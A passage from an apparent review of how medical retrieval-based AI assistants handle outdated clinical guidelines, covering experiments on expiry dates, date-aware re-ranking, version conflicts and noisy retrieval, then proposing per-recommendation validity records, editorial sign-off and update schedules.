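The stale-document study is limited as evidence about real assistants. The documents in its main prompts are single lines with a year and a recommendation, whereas a real passage includes conditions, exceptions and sometimes a notice that a newer edition exists. The neutral-prompt figures come from two small models. The automatic judge matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 answers, but on only 84% of those about platform rules. The team ran GPT-5.5 in June 2026 and tested no model from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families, so the study can't show whether those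 resist old documents better. GPT-5.5's result does show that knowing the right answer is not enough to keep a model from following an old document.

### Dates and expiry statements

An obvious remedy is to show the model the dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources show clearly when the old advice stopped applying. For each reversal, they gave a model two prompts with the same historical text, question and two answer options. Only the date of the question differed. In one prompt it fell while the text still applied, and in the other it fell after the replacement. A model that uses the date properly gives the old answer to the first prompt and the new answer to the second.

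The applicability gap, $G_m=R_m(1)-R_m(0)$, measures how much less often a model gives the old answer once the text has expired. $R_m(1)$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer while the text is valid, and $R_m(0)$ is the share after it has expired. A model that always gives the old answer while the text is valid and never afterward scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. Some of the study's prompts contained only the dates, while others also stated when the text stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

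| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only dates, the two large models switched answers on just six or seven of the 50 reversals. Once the prompt stated when the text had expired, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers on all 50, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on 47 or 50, depending on the format.

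Poor reasoning or missing information could explain the weak result with dates alone. Knowing that a text is from 2015 and a question is from 2026 doesn't tell a model whether the advice has changed. In the Spanish study of 113 recommendations, 78% were still valid four years after the search, so a model that rejected advice just for being four years old would usually be wrong. To switch from the old advice based on dates alone, a model must already know when the advice changed, which is the kind of knowledge retrieval should supply. With an expiry statement, the model only has to compare two dates.

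The team also examined the internal activity of the two large models and found evidence of such a comparison. They copied the activity at the position of the question's date from a prompt in which the text was valid into the matching prompt in which the text had expired. This transferred nearly all of the preference for the old answer, while copying the activity at the source's date had almost no effect. The components that carried the effect were also active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. The analysis covers at most 20 questions per model, chosen because the model had already switched correctly on them, so it explains successes better than failures.

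The small models improved much less. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers should remove expired text before it reaches the prompt, because a warning beside the text will often have no effect. Removing expired text and adding warnings both require the corpus to record when each recommendation ended, which a publication date does not show.

### Ranking documents by date

Search by meaning does not separate old advice from new. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) compared stored facts with later statements, using the same kind of similarity score that retrieval systems use. The average similarity was 0.812 for 22 statements that contradicted the original fact and 0.800 for 32 that repeated it. The sample is small, but the problem is general because an updated recommendation covers the same patients and drugs in much the same words, so both versions match the question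 about equally well.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes age into account. Each document's score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+r}{2}+\frac{b}{10}$$

where similarity measures how closely the document matches the question, $r$ runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest, and $b$ is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about replacement and 0 otherwise. Suppose an index covers 2006 to 2026. A document from 2015 has an $r$ of 0.45 and one from 2026 has an $r$ of 1, which gives the newer one an advantage of 0.275. The older document would rank higher only if its similarity score were more than 0.55 higher, which is unlikely for two versions of the same advice.

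The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, the re-ranker cut the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. For GPT-4o in medicine, the share fell from 62% to 53%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong. However, these shares appear to include questions that the models get wrong without any document.

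The re-ranker's gain depends on correct dates. Without dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but none of the changes was significant. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four fields, which is worse than ignoring dates. In a simpler, idealised test with perfect metadata, a rule that preferred the newest document cut GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none and a Claude model's from 27 of 77 to none. The team does not treat this as a realistic estimate.

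Even accurate publication dates would not be enough to rank the versions of NICE's diabetes guideline correctly. The stray 2022 PDF and the 2026 edition would get the same $r$, and the August 2025 draft would have ranked first before it applied to anyone.

### Old and new versions side by side

Often the model receives both the outdated and the current version, and a minor detail can then determine which one it uses. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and a collection date, meaning the day a system fetched it. In one example, an ice hockey player's team is Columbus in the older revision and Boston in the newer one.

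The team then swapped only the collection dates. When the older revision carried the date of the question and the newer one was marked as collected a day later, correct answers fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77% to 28%. In a follow-up on 128 other pages, losses were still 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. The effect nearly vanished when both collection dates were months after the question, so it affects questions about the present more than questions about the past. Some web-scraping tools return collection dates automatically, and an operator who passes them on to the model may mislead it.

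Newer models did much better. On the 128 pages, the swap changed the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by no more than 2.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Built-in reasoning may account for part of the difference, since turning it on in Qwen3.5 cut the loss from 30 points to 11. These results are the closest evidence on how the latest models handle old text, but they do not test stale-document poisoning, because the newer revision was always in the prompt and the models only had to choose it.

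An assistant that chooses the right version of the evidence must still apply it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the new edition and asked for the updated recommendation. An automatic judge decided whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole revision.

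Of the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, 98.0% reflected the change, 91.6% were clinically correct, and 77.9% included the whole revision. About one in 12 was therefore clinically wrong even though the new evidence was in the prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small model, reflected 90.8% of the changes but fully included only 58.5%. For changes that replaced one recommendation with another, it reflected 94.5% and fully included 41.1%.

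The small model rarely repeated old advice outright. Outdated content remained in 5.9% of its answers overall, in 10.7% of those about a change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and in 3.0% of those about something newly added to the guideline. Most key references in the Spanish study changed the certainty of a recommendation rather than its direction, so the most common kind of update is also one of the most likely to leave old content in an answer.

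Prompting the model to prefer the new evidence over the old advice reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. It had no detectable effect on how often the model included the whole revision.

GPT-5 both extracted the changes and judged the answers, so its errors could affect both steps. Two clinicians therefore checked 300 of the small model's answers and found that 52.0% fully included the revision, slightly fewer than the 57.3% that GPT-5 had counted. An answer can omit a detail without endangering anyone, but the clinicians judged 61 of the other 144 answers clinically incorrect.

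A model can also overreact to an update. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) includes cases in which the guideline relevant to a question has changed but the correct answer has not. A model that changes its answer in such a case has applied the new guidance to a patient it does not cover.

### Current documents drowned out by others

In the experiments on versions, someone had already found the right text. A real assistant has to search for it, and more searching does not always help. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to each of two research toolkits that can search the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni, and repeated their 721 questions. GPT-5's score on current advice rose from this experiment's baseline of 79.7% to 85.3% with ToolUniverse, but fell to 76.6% with Biomni. GPT-4.1's score moved by about one point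 in either direction.

With 721 questions, a difference of less than about four points could be chance. The drop with Biomni is therefore uncertain, and only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse clearly improved. The tools helped more with questions about earlier editions. GPT-5 gained 14 points on these with ToolUniverse but still answered only 52% correctly.

Guan and colleagues traced one wrong answer step by step. The model had found the right guideline, but a web search then added other documents to the prompt, and the model chose an answer that the guideline did not support. They attribute the error to conflict between the sources, but one trace can't prove that or show how often such conflict causes errors.

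In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements on the answers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. For each question, the system retrieved 16 passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines, textbooks and a medical reference work. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the 16 passages supported a third of the statements a correct answer needed.

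The models did not filter this material well. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question, although about 3.5 relevant ones were available. Without retrieval, 68% of its answers had no factual errors, compared with 62% with retrieval. Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% and 95.2%.

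Lewis and colleagues' search almost always found the right passage, but on a much easier test. Kim and colleagues searched a vast mixed collection with questions that nobody had matched to it. Operators can expect results between the two, depending on how well their corpus fits their users' questions.

As remedies, the team also trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and had the system search again, using the model's first answer as the query. Together these raised Llama's score by up to 12 points over no retrieval on one exam benchmark. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest benchmarks, and nothing on three where it already scored at least 86%. Both models are now old. The pattern fits the estimate for outdated documents, since retrieval can do little to help a model that already knows the answers and can still lower its score.

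*Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI handles treatment outcomes, describes an answer from OpenEvidence, an assistant that doctors already use to query the medical literature. The answer followed a guideline and recommended raising the dose of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys remove more water, when the patient needed less. It also left out newer guidelines and gave no hint that the reasoning in other sources might differ. A single case can't show how common such answers are.

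In the most recent test, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. From topics that had changed, they built 630 patient scenarios whose correct management follows the newer edition. Web search helped Google's Gemini models follow the new guidance, raising their share of correct answers by 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 points on general scenarios. This difference is what one would expect if model memory is weakest on recent changes. The models still did much better with the relevant guidance in the prompt than with web search.

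The researchers work mainly at Google and used a Gemini model to grade the answers, though they calibrated it against doctors' ratings. They also found that the amount of text matters even with the right source. On their general scenarios, models given a condensed excerpt of the relevant guidance consistently did better than models given the whole article, which contained the same advice along with everything else on the topic.

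## What must the corpus record, and who decides what stays in it?

In the stale-document experiments, the large open-weight models mostly stopped following old advice once the prompt included the date it had expired. Documents rarely contain that date, so someone has to find and store it. The operator needs a separate record for each piece of advice in the corpus, and people with the authority to change those records.

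### Managing recommendations instead of files

The corpus should track individual recommendations, not just PDFs that are replaced when a new edition appears. Guideline groups used to work in much the same way, revising whole guidelines every few years. *Living guideline recommendations* (Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems with this approach. Some recommendations stay outdated until the next round, and the panel wastes effort on others whose evidence hasn't changed. The paper proposes revising each recommendation as soon as relevant evidence appears. *A Framework for the Development of Living Practice Guidelines in Health Care*, which drew on 51 people with experience of guidelines, adopts this as a major principle.

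The World Health Organization had more than 400 recommendations on maternal and perinatal health to keep current. According to *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations*, it now sets priorities among them, and it published 25 new or updated ones in 2017 and 2018. NHMRC's *Updating* (2024) advises groups to give each recommendation its own review date.

Replacing the whole file is workable when the issuer publishes a complete new edition. Otherwise, a file is too large a unit to keep or delete as a whole. On the Spanish figures, a guideline with 100 recommendations would contain about 22 outdated ones four years after its literature search. Keeping the file exposes users to all 22, and deleting it removes 78 that are still valid. Replacing files also hides what changed, so nobody knows which hospital protocols based on the old text need review.

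When a guideline is split up, the record needs to link recommendations that depend on each other. Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues point out that advice to give treatment A may depend on advice to run test X first, so a change to the testing advice can undermine the treatment advice. Each recommendation also needs a stable identifier. When McFarlane and colleagues tracked NICE's COVID-19 recommendations, they had to number those in two of the guidelines by hand. In *Development of computable guidelines*, a checklist for guidelines that software can process, Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) ask guideline authors to label every recommendation separately so that it can carry a unique identifier. Until issuers do this, operators have to assign identifiers themselves and shouldn't rely on the printed numbers, which can shift when a panel inserts a recommendation.

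### What each record contains

| Field | What it holds | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The body responsible for the recommendation | A hospital leaflet overrides a national guideline |
| Jurisdiction | The country or health system where it applies | A doctor in England gets American screening advice |
| Population | The patients it covers, with exclusions | Advice for people with heart failure reaches someone without it |
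| Evidence cut-off date | The date of the last search behind it | A recent publication date passes for recent evidence |
| Validity interval | The day it starts to apply and the day it stops | The assistant uses a draft too early or old advice too late |
| Replaces, replaced by | The identifiers of earlier and later recommendations | Two versions both count as current |
| Retraction status | Any retraction of the text or of a study behind it | A discredited trial keeps supporting an answer |
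| Certainty | The rating of the evidence, stored beside the strength of the recommendation | A tentative "consider" becomes "prescribe" |
| Version | One number for the text and one for the record | Nobody can reconstruct an earlier answer |
| Date last checked | The day somebody last compared the record with the issuer's own text | A neglected record looks like a confirmed one |

The issuer field also determines which body may replace a recommendation, so NICE can replace its own. A newer American guideline can contradict a NICE recommendation but can't end its validity in England, so the operator should record a disagreement and leave both validity intervals open.

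The validity interval needs an exact rule. If $s$ is the first day a recommendation applies and $e$ is the first day it no longer does, the assistant may use it for a question about day $t$ when

$$s\le t<e$$

An empty $e$ means that the recommendation is still in force. The period excludes its last day so that only one recommendation applies on 18 February 2026, when the old diabetes advice ended and the new advice began. For an ordinary question, $t$ is today, but for the lawyer who asks what a doctor should have prescribed in 2024, it is the date of the prescription.

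These two dates describe the world, and the operator also has to log when it entered them in the corpus. Suppose the operator entered the diabetes change a week late, on 25 February. The updated record would correctly show that the old advice ended on the 18th, but only the log would show that the assistant was still using the old record when it gave a wrong answer on the 20th.

Issuers often know that a text will change before they revise it. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish a COVID-19 update after deciding that one was necessary. NHMRC recommends documenting that an update is due even if work on it starts later. An operator can copy such a notice into the record so that the assistant gives the current advice and mentions the pending revision.

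Links between versions are easy to misread. FHIR, a format for exchanging health data published by the standards organisation HL7, has many of the fields above. HL7's *RelatedArtifactType* (2023) distinguishes a "successor", which only comes later in a series, from a text that replaces another. NICE's August 2025 draft was a later version of the old diabetes advice but did not replace it. Software that treated the two links as equivalent would have retired the old advice six months too early.

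### One record before and after a replacement

The table follows the metformin advice through NICE's revision. The identifiers, version numbers and checking dates are invented.

| Field | Old record, 17 February 2026 | Old record, 18 February 2026 | New record, 18 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | DM-014 | DM-014 | DM-091 |
| Advice | Standard-release metformin first | Unchanged | Modified-release metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor |
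| Issuer and jurisdiction | NICE, England | Unchanged | NICE, England |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Unchanged | Adults with type 2 diabetes and no other condition that calls for different treatment |
| Evidence cut-off | Before December 2015 | Unchanged | Before August 2025 |
| Valid from | 2 December 2015 | Unchanged | 18 February 2026 |
| Valid until | Open | 18 February 2026 | Open |
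| Replaces | Nothing in this corpus | Unchanged | DM-014 |
| Replaced by | Nothing | DM-091 and the records for other patient groups | Nothing |
| Retraction | None found | None found | None found |
| Certainty | Link to NICE's evidence review | Unchanged | Link to NICE's new evidence review |
| Version (text, record) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Last checked | 2 February 2026 | 18 February 2026 | 18 February 2026 |

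Four fields of the old record changed, but its advice did not. NICE replaced one old recommendation with several new ones because it now separates groups of patients that it used to treat alike. With a single "newer version" link, a patient with heart failure would get the wrong recommendation.

### Five operations

To admit a recommendation, the editor first copies the text from the issuer's own site, then fills in the fields and searches the corpus for records on the same patients and the same decision. The editor can add a draft without a start date, in which case the rule above never selects it.

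Replacing one recommendation with another takes more care, and the order of the steps matters:

1. The editor admits the new recommendation with its start date, which may lie in the future.
2. The editor confirms which records it replaces, and for which patients. If it covers only people with kidney disease, the old record stays open for everyone else.
3. The database enters the end date and both links in a single step, so that no question matches both versions or neither.
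4. The software removes the old passages from the ordinary index. Until it finishes, a filter on the validity interval keeps them out of the results.
5. Somebody puts the affected question to the assistant and reads the answer.

When an issuer withdraws advice without replacing it, the editor closes the interval, gives the reason and leaves "replaced by" empty. The editor should also replace the passage with a short notice that the search can retrieve, stating who withdrew the recommendation and when. If the editor only deletes the passage, the model may answer from its training data, which probably contains the withdrawn advice.

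Retired text is undisputed but no longer maintained, such as the Australian COVID-19 guideline after August 2023. An operator may still allow it in answers that show the date of the last evidence search, but withdrawn text should never appear as current advice.

Restoring a recommendation corrects a mistaken closure. For example, software might confuse a general recommendation with a new one for a narrower group and close the general one. Users may not notice that valid advice is missing, because the assistant still answers. The editor reopens the recommendation's interval under a new record version, puts its passages back in the index and leaves the mistaken entry in the log.

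### Why old versions stay but don't answer

The corpus should keep replaced text, though deleting it would be simpler, because it is needed to address the lawyer's question and to explain an answer that a doctor acted on last year. Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues want guideline groups to give access to each earlier version, along with its evidence tables, the panel members and their declared interests.

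However, the old version has to stay out of ordinary searches because models often follow outdated text even when they could give the current answer without it. A filter that runs before the model receives any text doesn't rely on the model to reject outdated versions. Historical questions can use a separate search in which the user or the software sets the date, and the answer should state that date.

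A retracted study needs different treatment from replaced advice. The old metformin recommendation was right by the standards of its time, and a historical answer can present it that way. Under HL7's definition, retracted content should no longer count as part of the public record. An operator can keep a retracted paper for audit, but an answer about 2020 should identify it as retracted even if doctors trusted it then.

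### How a withdrawn text survives

Old text can still reach users after an editor has correctly closed a record. One reason is that software splits documents into overlapping passages. *Guide-RAG* (DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for questions about Long COVID (symptoms that persist after the infection) that uses passages of 1,200 characters with an overlap of 600. Nearly every sentence is therefore in two passages, and deleting one passage leaves the sentence in the other. The system that Lewis and colleagues built over NICE's guidelines has both a keyword index and an index by meaning, and a deletion has to reach both. Each passage should carry the identifiers of all the recommendations it contains, so that the software can find every copy.

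Text derived from a recommendation is harder to trace. A hospital protocol may paraphrase it, a language model may have summarised it for patients, and the assistant may have stored an answer for reuse. HL7 has a "derived from" link for adapted versions. If the operator records this link whenever text is derived, a withdrawal can trigger a search for everything based directly or indirectly on the recommendation. Without such links, the operator has to compare texts, and a person has to review the matches because similarity scores barely distinguish a passage that repeats old advice from one that contradicts it.

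Outdated advice can also come from copies outside the corpus. An assistant that also searches the open web can fetch an old copy of a guideline, such as the 2022 diabetes PDF, even if the operator's own records are correct, so web search needs a list of permitted sites. Restoring the index from last month's backup can also bring back outdated advice, so the operator has to apply the log of changes made since that backup before the index goes live.

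To handle retractions, the corpus also needs a link in the other direction, from each recommendation to the studies behind it. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for journal articles, has distributed the Retraction Watch database of retracted papers free of charge since 2023. Software can regularly check the identifier of every study in the corpus against this database. Cochrane makes this easier for its own reviews by providing downloadable packages with the included studies, risk-of-bias judgements, analyses and references in machine-readable formats, which Flemyng, Grohmann and colleagues describe in *Enhancing underlying data from Cochrane Reviews*.

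A match should prompt a review rather than an automatic withdrawal, since one retracted trial among twenty may change nothing. Guideline issuers also withdraw advice on their own websites, and a list of retracted journal articles won't include those withdrawals.

### Four designs

Published assistants differ widely in how they choose their documents and in what they record about them.

| Assistant | How documents get in | What the team tested | Provision for updates |
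|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza in children | Systematic search up to 4 September 2026 | 80 questions, with and without the corpus | Versions, validity periods, replacement links and rollback, all untested |
| Long COVID | One specialist's choice | 20 questions on six alternative corpora | None described |
| Joint replacement | Guidelines from the last ten years | 292 patient records, with and without the corpus | None described |
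| General treatment plans | All articles in a StatPearls download of 2 March 2025 | 21 cases, three runs each | Re-indexing planned |

The influenza assistant comes closest to the record set out above. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, built from 142 publications, with 3,211 nodes and 19,671 relationships. Each fact links to its publication and to the passage it came from. If two sources give different doses, the graph keeps both, each under its own source, so an editor can remove one without changing the other.

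In the update process that Li and colleagues designed, software would compare each new finding with the graph and classify it as new, unchanged, modified or conflicting, and a person would check the result. Replaced facts would become inactive but remain in the database, and each update would have a version number and an evidence cut-off date. The evaluation did not cover any of this. The graph's predefined queries filter by age and dose, but the description mentions no filter for whether a fact is still valid. Marking a fact inactive keeps it out of query results only if every query excludes inactive facts.

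Their evaluation does support the links to sources. Three clinicians who didn't know which version had produced an answer rated accuracy at 3.05 out of 5 with the graph and 2.02 without it. They found unsupported statements in 11 of 78 answers from the model alone and in none from the model with the graph. But the team wrote the questions from the publications in the graph, so the test mostly measured whether the system could return what the team had put in. Four of the five physicians who tried the system said they had found both the publication and the exact passage behind an answer.

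Of the four studies, only the one on Long COVID compared corpora. DiGiacomo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer under six conditions: with a single American guideline, that guideline plus three systematic reviews, 110 of the guideline's references, PubMed, a web search restricted to peer-reviewed publications, and no documents. A model then judged the answers in pairs. The guideline with three reviews won 57.5% to 65% of its overall comparisons.

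A 65% win rate on 20 questions is 13 wins, and a fair coin would do at least that well 13% of the time. The judge was also GPT-4o, and no human checked its verdicts. One example is more persuasive than the percentages. When asked about problems with the nervous system's control of heart rate, the assistant with PubMed recommended exercise training, based on a review that extrapolated from other diseases. Long COVID specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make patients worse. The assistant with the four chosen documents advised tailoring activity to the patient. This favours selection by an expert, but the study covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show how well a corpus of four documents would perform as it got older.

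Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment*, required their 21 guidelines on care around joint replacement to be no more than ten years old, relevant to these patients, and from a recognised professional society or the reference site UpToDate. The age limit is simple to apply but lets through a lot of outdated advice. If recommendations go out of date at 6% a year, which fits the Spanish sample, and the guidelines' ages are spread evenly over the ten years, about a quarter of the recommendations are outdated.

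The rule can also exclude current advice. NICE's 2026 diabetes guideline still has a publication date of 2 December 2015, so a ten-year limit applied in March 2026 would reject it.

Wu and colleagues tested the corpus on records from 292 patients. Models with the corpus did not score anaesthetic or cardiac risk significantly better than the same models without it, and one model's accuracy on the anaesthetic score fell from 55.1% to 52.7%. The results don't separate the effect of old guidelines from other causes, such as the short extracts. The model received only three 500-character passages per question, which leaves little room for conditions and none for a history of revisions.

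The assistant for general treatment plans described in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues, 2025) keeps very little information about its documents. The team downloaded 9,559 articles from StatPearls, a peer-reviewed medical reference, and removed the publishing details and reference lists as clutter before indexing. The index stores only a file name, a passage number, the text and its embedding, so the software can't filter by date or trace a retracted study. Each citation links to StatPearls, where the article may have changed since the download.

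In the team's test, 62 of 63 treatment plans met all four criteria, which were correct citations, no duplicate citations, proper citation formatting and suitability for the case. The criteria did not include whether the cited advice was still current. The team intends to index the latest versions when it changes its embedding model, so the age of the medical content depends on an unrelated technical decision.

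None of the four teams replaced a document and then checked whether the answers changed to match. The case for validity intervals and replacement links therefore rests on the experiments with expiry statements and the practice of guideline groups. No published trial of a complete assistant supports it yet.

### Editors, interests and sign-off

A guideline panel decides what doctors should do. The operator's editors decide only which panels the assistant follows, whether a new text replaces an old one, and for which patients. They still need medical knowledge, because matching the new diabetes recommendations to the old one requires working out which patients moved to which treatment.

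Living guidelines offer a model for staffing. Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues suggest recruiting in advance panel members who will meet online at short notice, and more peer reviewers than needed, all of whom have promised to reply quickly. An outside body can approve the panel's decisions, as the NHMRC regularly did with Australia's COVID-19 recommendations, according to *The National COVID‐19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce*. Most operators can't afford a panel, but they can name an editor and a deputy for each specialty.

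Some changes need less scrutiny than others. Chehab and colleagues ask guideline groups to label updates as minor or major, depending on whether they affect clinical decisions, and to list all the changes in one place. An operator could let one editor approve a corrected link and require a second approval when the advice changes. In NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, 17% of the changes were minor, so this would save only a modest amount of review work.

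For urgent safety withdrawals, however, one person should be able to bar a text immediately and have a colleague review the decision afterwards. A mistaken withdrawal can be reversed using the log, but a patient may already have acted on dangerous advice that was left up overnight.

Software can prepare much of this work by spotting new editions and proposing links, but it shouldn't approve them, because even strong models sometimes leave out part of a revision.

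Editors' interests matter because their decisions affect sales. The new diabetes advice adds a second drug for most patients, so an editor with shares in a manufacturer would gain from admitting the advice early, and one who works for a cost-cutting insurer might prefer to wait. Chehab and colleagues want guideline organisations to have a clear policy on conflicts of interest, peer review and updating, with a lasting link to the public documentation, and an operator can do the same. FHIR has separate fields for author, editor, reviewer and endorser, so the operator can record who was responsible for each decision.

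The audit trail should record who changed which field, when, why and based on which source. It also has to link to the assistant's answers. If the assistant logs the identifier and version of every record it uses, the operator can find and warn everyone who received a recommendation after it was no longer in force.

### Machine-readable guidelines

Operators would have far less to fill in by hand if issuers published these records themselves. Cochrane compares the current state of evidence data to nineteenth-century railways, whose companies laid tracks of different widths. *Making our evidence more usable* commits Cochrane to evidence that is open, timely and reusable by other software.

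FHIR is the closest thing to a shared standard. Its metadata for clinical knowledge includes the publisher, jurisdiction, approval date, last review, period of use, and a status of draft, active or retired, but has no separate field for the evidence cut-off date. HL7's *RecommendationJustification* covers the evidence and judgements behind a recommendation, but it is still a draft. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, which covers turning a recommendation into a reusable software package, is more established, and a third version is in preparation.

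In Germany, for example, practice lags far behind the standards. The Association of the Scientific Medical Societies in Germany (AWMF) runs the national guideline registry, which has no comprehensive digital version. AWMF's *Dissolve-E* (2026) is a draft format for a digital registry, with fields for each recommendation, its certainty under several rating systems, and the people involved. The project has about €2.8 million in public funding and runs until March 2027.

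Cost may hold other issuers back. Chehab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether guideline groups can find the informatics staff they need or how much those staff would cost. They expect the investment to pay off because hospitals would no longer each have to interpret the same guideline.

### What regulators ask for

England's rules for clinical software apply to outdated sources only indirectly. Sarvari and colleagues, some of whom developed the product they evaluated, describe the requirements for selling to the National Health Service (NHS). The manufacturer must meet the safety standard DCB0129, and the organisation using the software must meet DCB0160. These standards are legally binding under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Both parties must complete a clinical risk assessment under a qualified Clinical Safety Officer, and must monitor and record incidents after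 the software goes live.

The NHS also applies its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and accessibility and usability. None of these areas deals specifically with how current a tool's sources are.

The risk assessment is therefore the natural place to list answers based on withdrawn guidance as a hazard, and to name the filter, editor and log meant to prevent them. A hospital that adds its own protocols to a vendor's corpus has to assess those protocols itself, because the vendor can't know when the hospital revises them.

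## How often should the corpus be checked and updated?

An expiry date in a record protects users only after an editor enters it. Two delays keep the assistant giving the old advice until then. The source lag is the time from the research that undermines a recommendation until the issuer revises it. The copy lag is the time from that revision until it appears in the assistant's answers. Copying the source more often shortens only the copy lag.

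A short source lag doesn't guarantee a short copy lag. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) living guidelines, which can change at any time. The software marks a guideline as updated if its text contains explicit update wording, and a separate check compares each answer with the newest version in the index. The evaluation used 57 breast and prostate cancer guidelines, which were indexed once. If ASCO revised one of them the next day, neither safeguard would detect the change, because both examine only text already in the index.

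### Estimating the outdated share

Three quantities give a rough estimate of how much of a corpus is outdated at any moment: the yearly rate $r$ at which recommendations expire, the number of years $T$ between checks for changes, and the number of years $L$ it takes to process a change. This is an original calculation, not a published result.

An expiry can fall anywhere between two checks, so on average half an interval passes before the next check finds it. The average delay is therefore

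$$D=\frac{T}{2}+L$$

A recommendation is valid for $1/r$ years on average, then stays in the corpus for another $D$ years until its replacement starts the cycle again. The outdated share is the outdated part of that cycle:

$$\frac{D}{1/r+D}=\frac{rD}{1+rD}$$

For an ordinary topic, $r=0.08$ matches the first-year rate in the Spanish sample of 113 recommendations. For a fast-moving topic, $r=1$ is somewhat higher than the rate for NICE's COVID-19 drug advice, whose median life of 335 days implies a constant rate of about 0.75. The processing time is 29 days, the average McFarlane and colleagues measured from NICE's decision to update a COVID-19 recommendation to publication of the update.

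| Check interval | Average delay | Outdated at $r=0.08$ | Outdated at $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 212 days | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Quarterly | 75 days | 1.6% | 17.0% |
| Monthly | 44 days | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| Daily | 30 days | 0.6% | 7.5% |

In a corpus of 1,000 ordinary recommendations, switching from yearly to monthly checks removes about 35 outdated ones. Switching from monthly to daily removes about three more but takes 30 times as many checks. With monthly checks, processing accounts for 29 of the 44 days of delay, and checking more often doesn't shorten processing. An operator who checks monthly but processes changes within a week would have 0.5% of recommendations outdated on an ordinary topic and 5.7% on a fast one, both lower than with daily checks and a 29-day processing lag.

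These shares apply to single recommendations. If an answer combines five that expire independently, the chance that at least one is outdated is about 20% with yearly checks and 5% with monthly ones.

NICE's average of 29 days is fast for an organisation that has to weigh evidence. McFarlane and colleagues credit the speed partly to a standing expert panel and to data that other organisations had already assembled. The average ranged from 25 days for advice on organising services to 48 days for advice on patients' experience of care. An operator who only copies finished recommendations can be faster, because the remaining work is matching the new text to the old records and testing the answers.

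By the same formula, copying revisions faster helps little when the source itself is slow. Suppose an issuer searches the literature every three years, as Shekelle and colleagues advised in 2001, and publishes 25 months after the search, the median for German guidelines. The average source lag is then 18 + 25 = 43 months. At $r=0.08$, about 22% of the recommendations would be outdated even if the assistant copied every revision instantly, and about 25% if it copied them yearly. Copying more often than yearly can therefore remove at most two or three percentage points. The operator can reduce the rest only by choosing a better-maintained source or by watching for new evidence independently.

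### Where the model fails

In the model, recommendations expire one at a time at a steady rate, but guideline groups often replace many at once, as NICE did with its diabetes advice in February 2026. The outdated share of a small corpus may therefore stay close to zero for months and then jump. A large revision also lengthens the editors' queue, so updates take longest when the most advice is outdated.

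The formula also assumes that every check finds every change. If a check finds a change with probability $p$, the average delay grows by $T(1-p)/p$. With $p=0.8$, the delay grows by three months for yearly checks and about a week for monthly ones. Some methods of checking miss a change every time. NICE's diabetes guideline still has its 2015 publication date, so software that compares only publication dates would never detect the 2026 revision, but software that compares the full text would.

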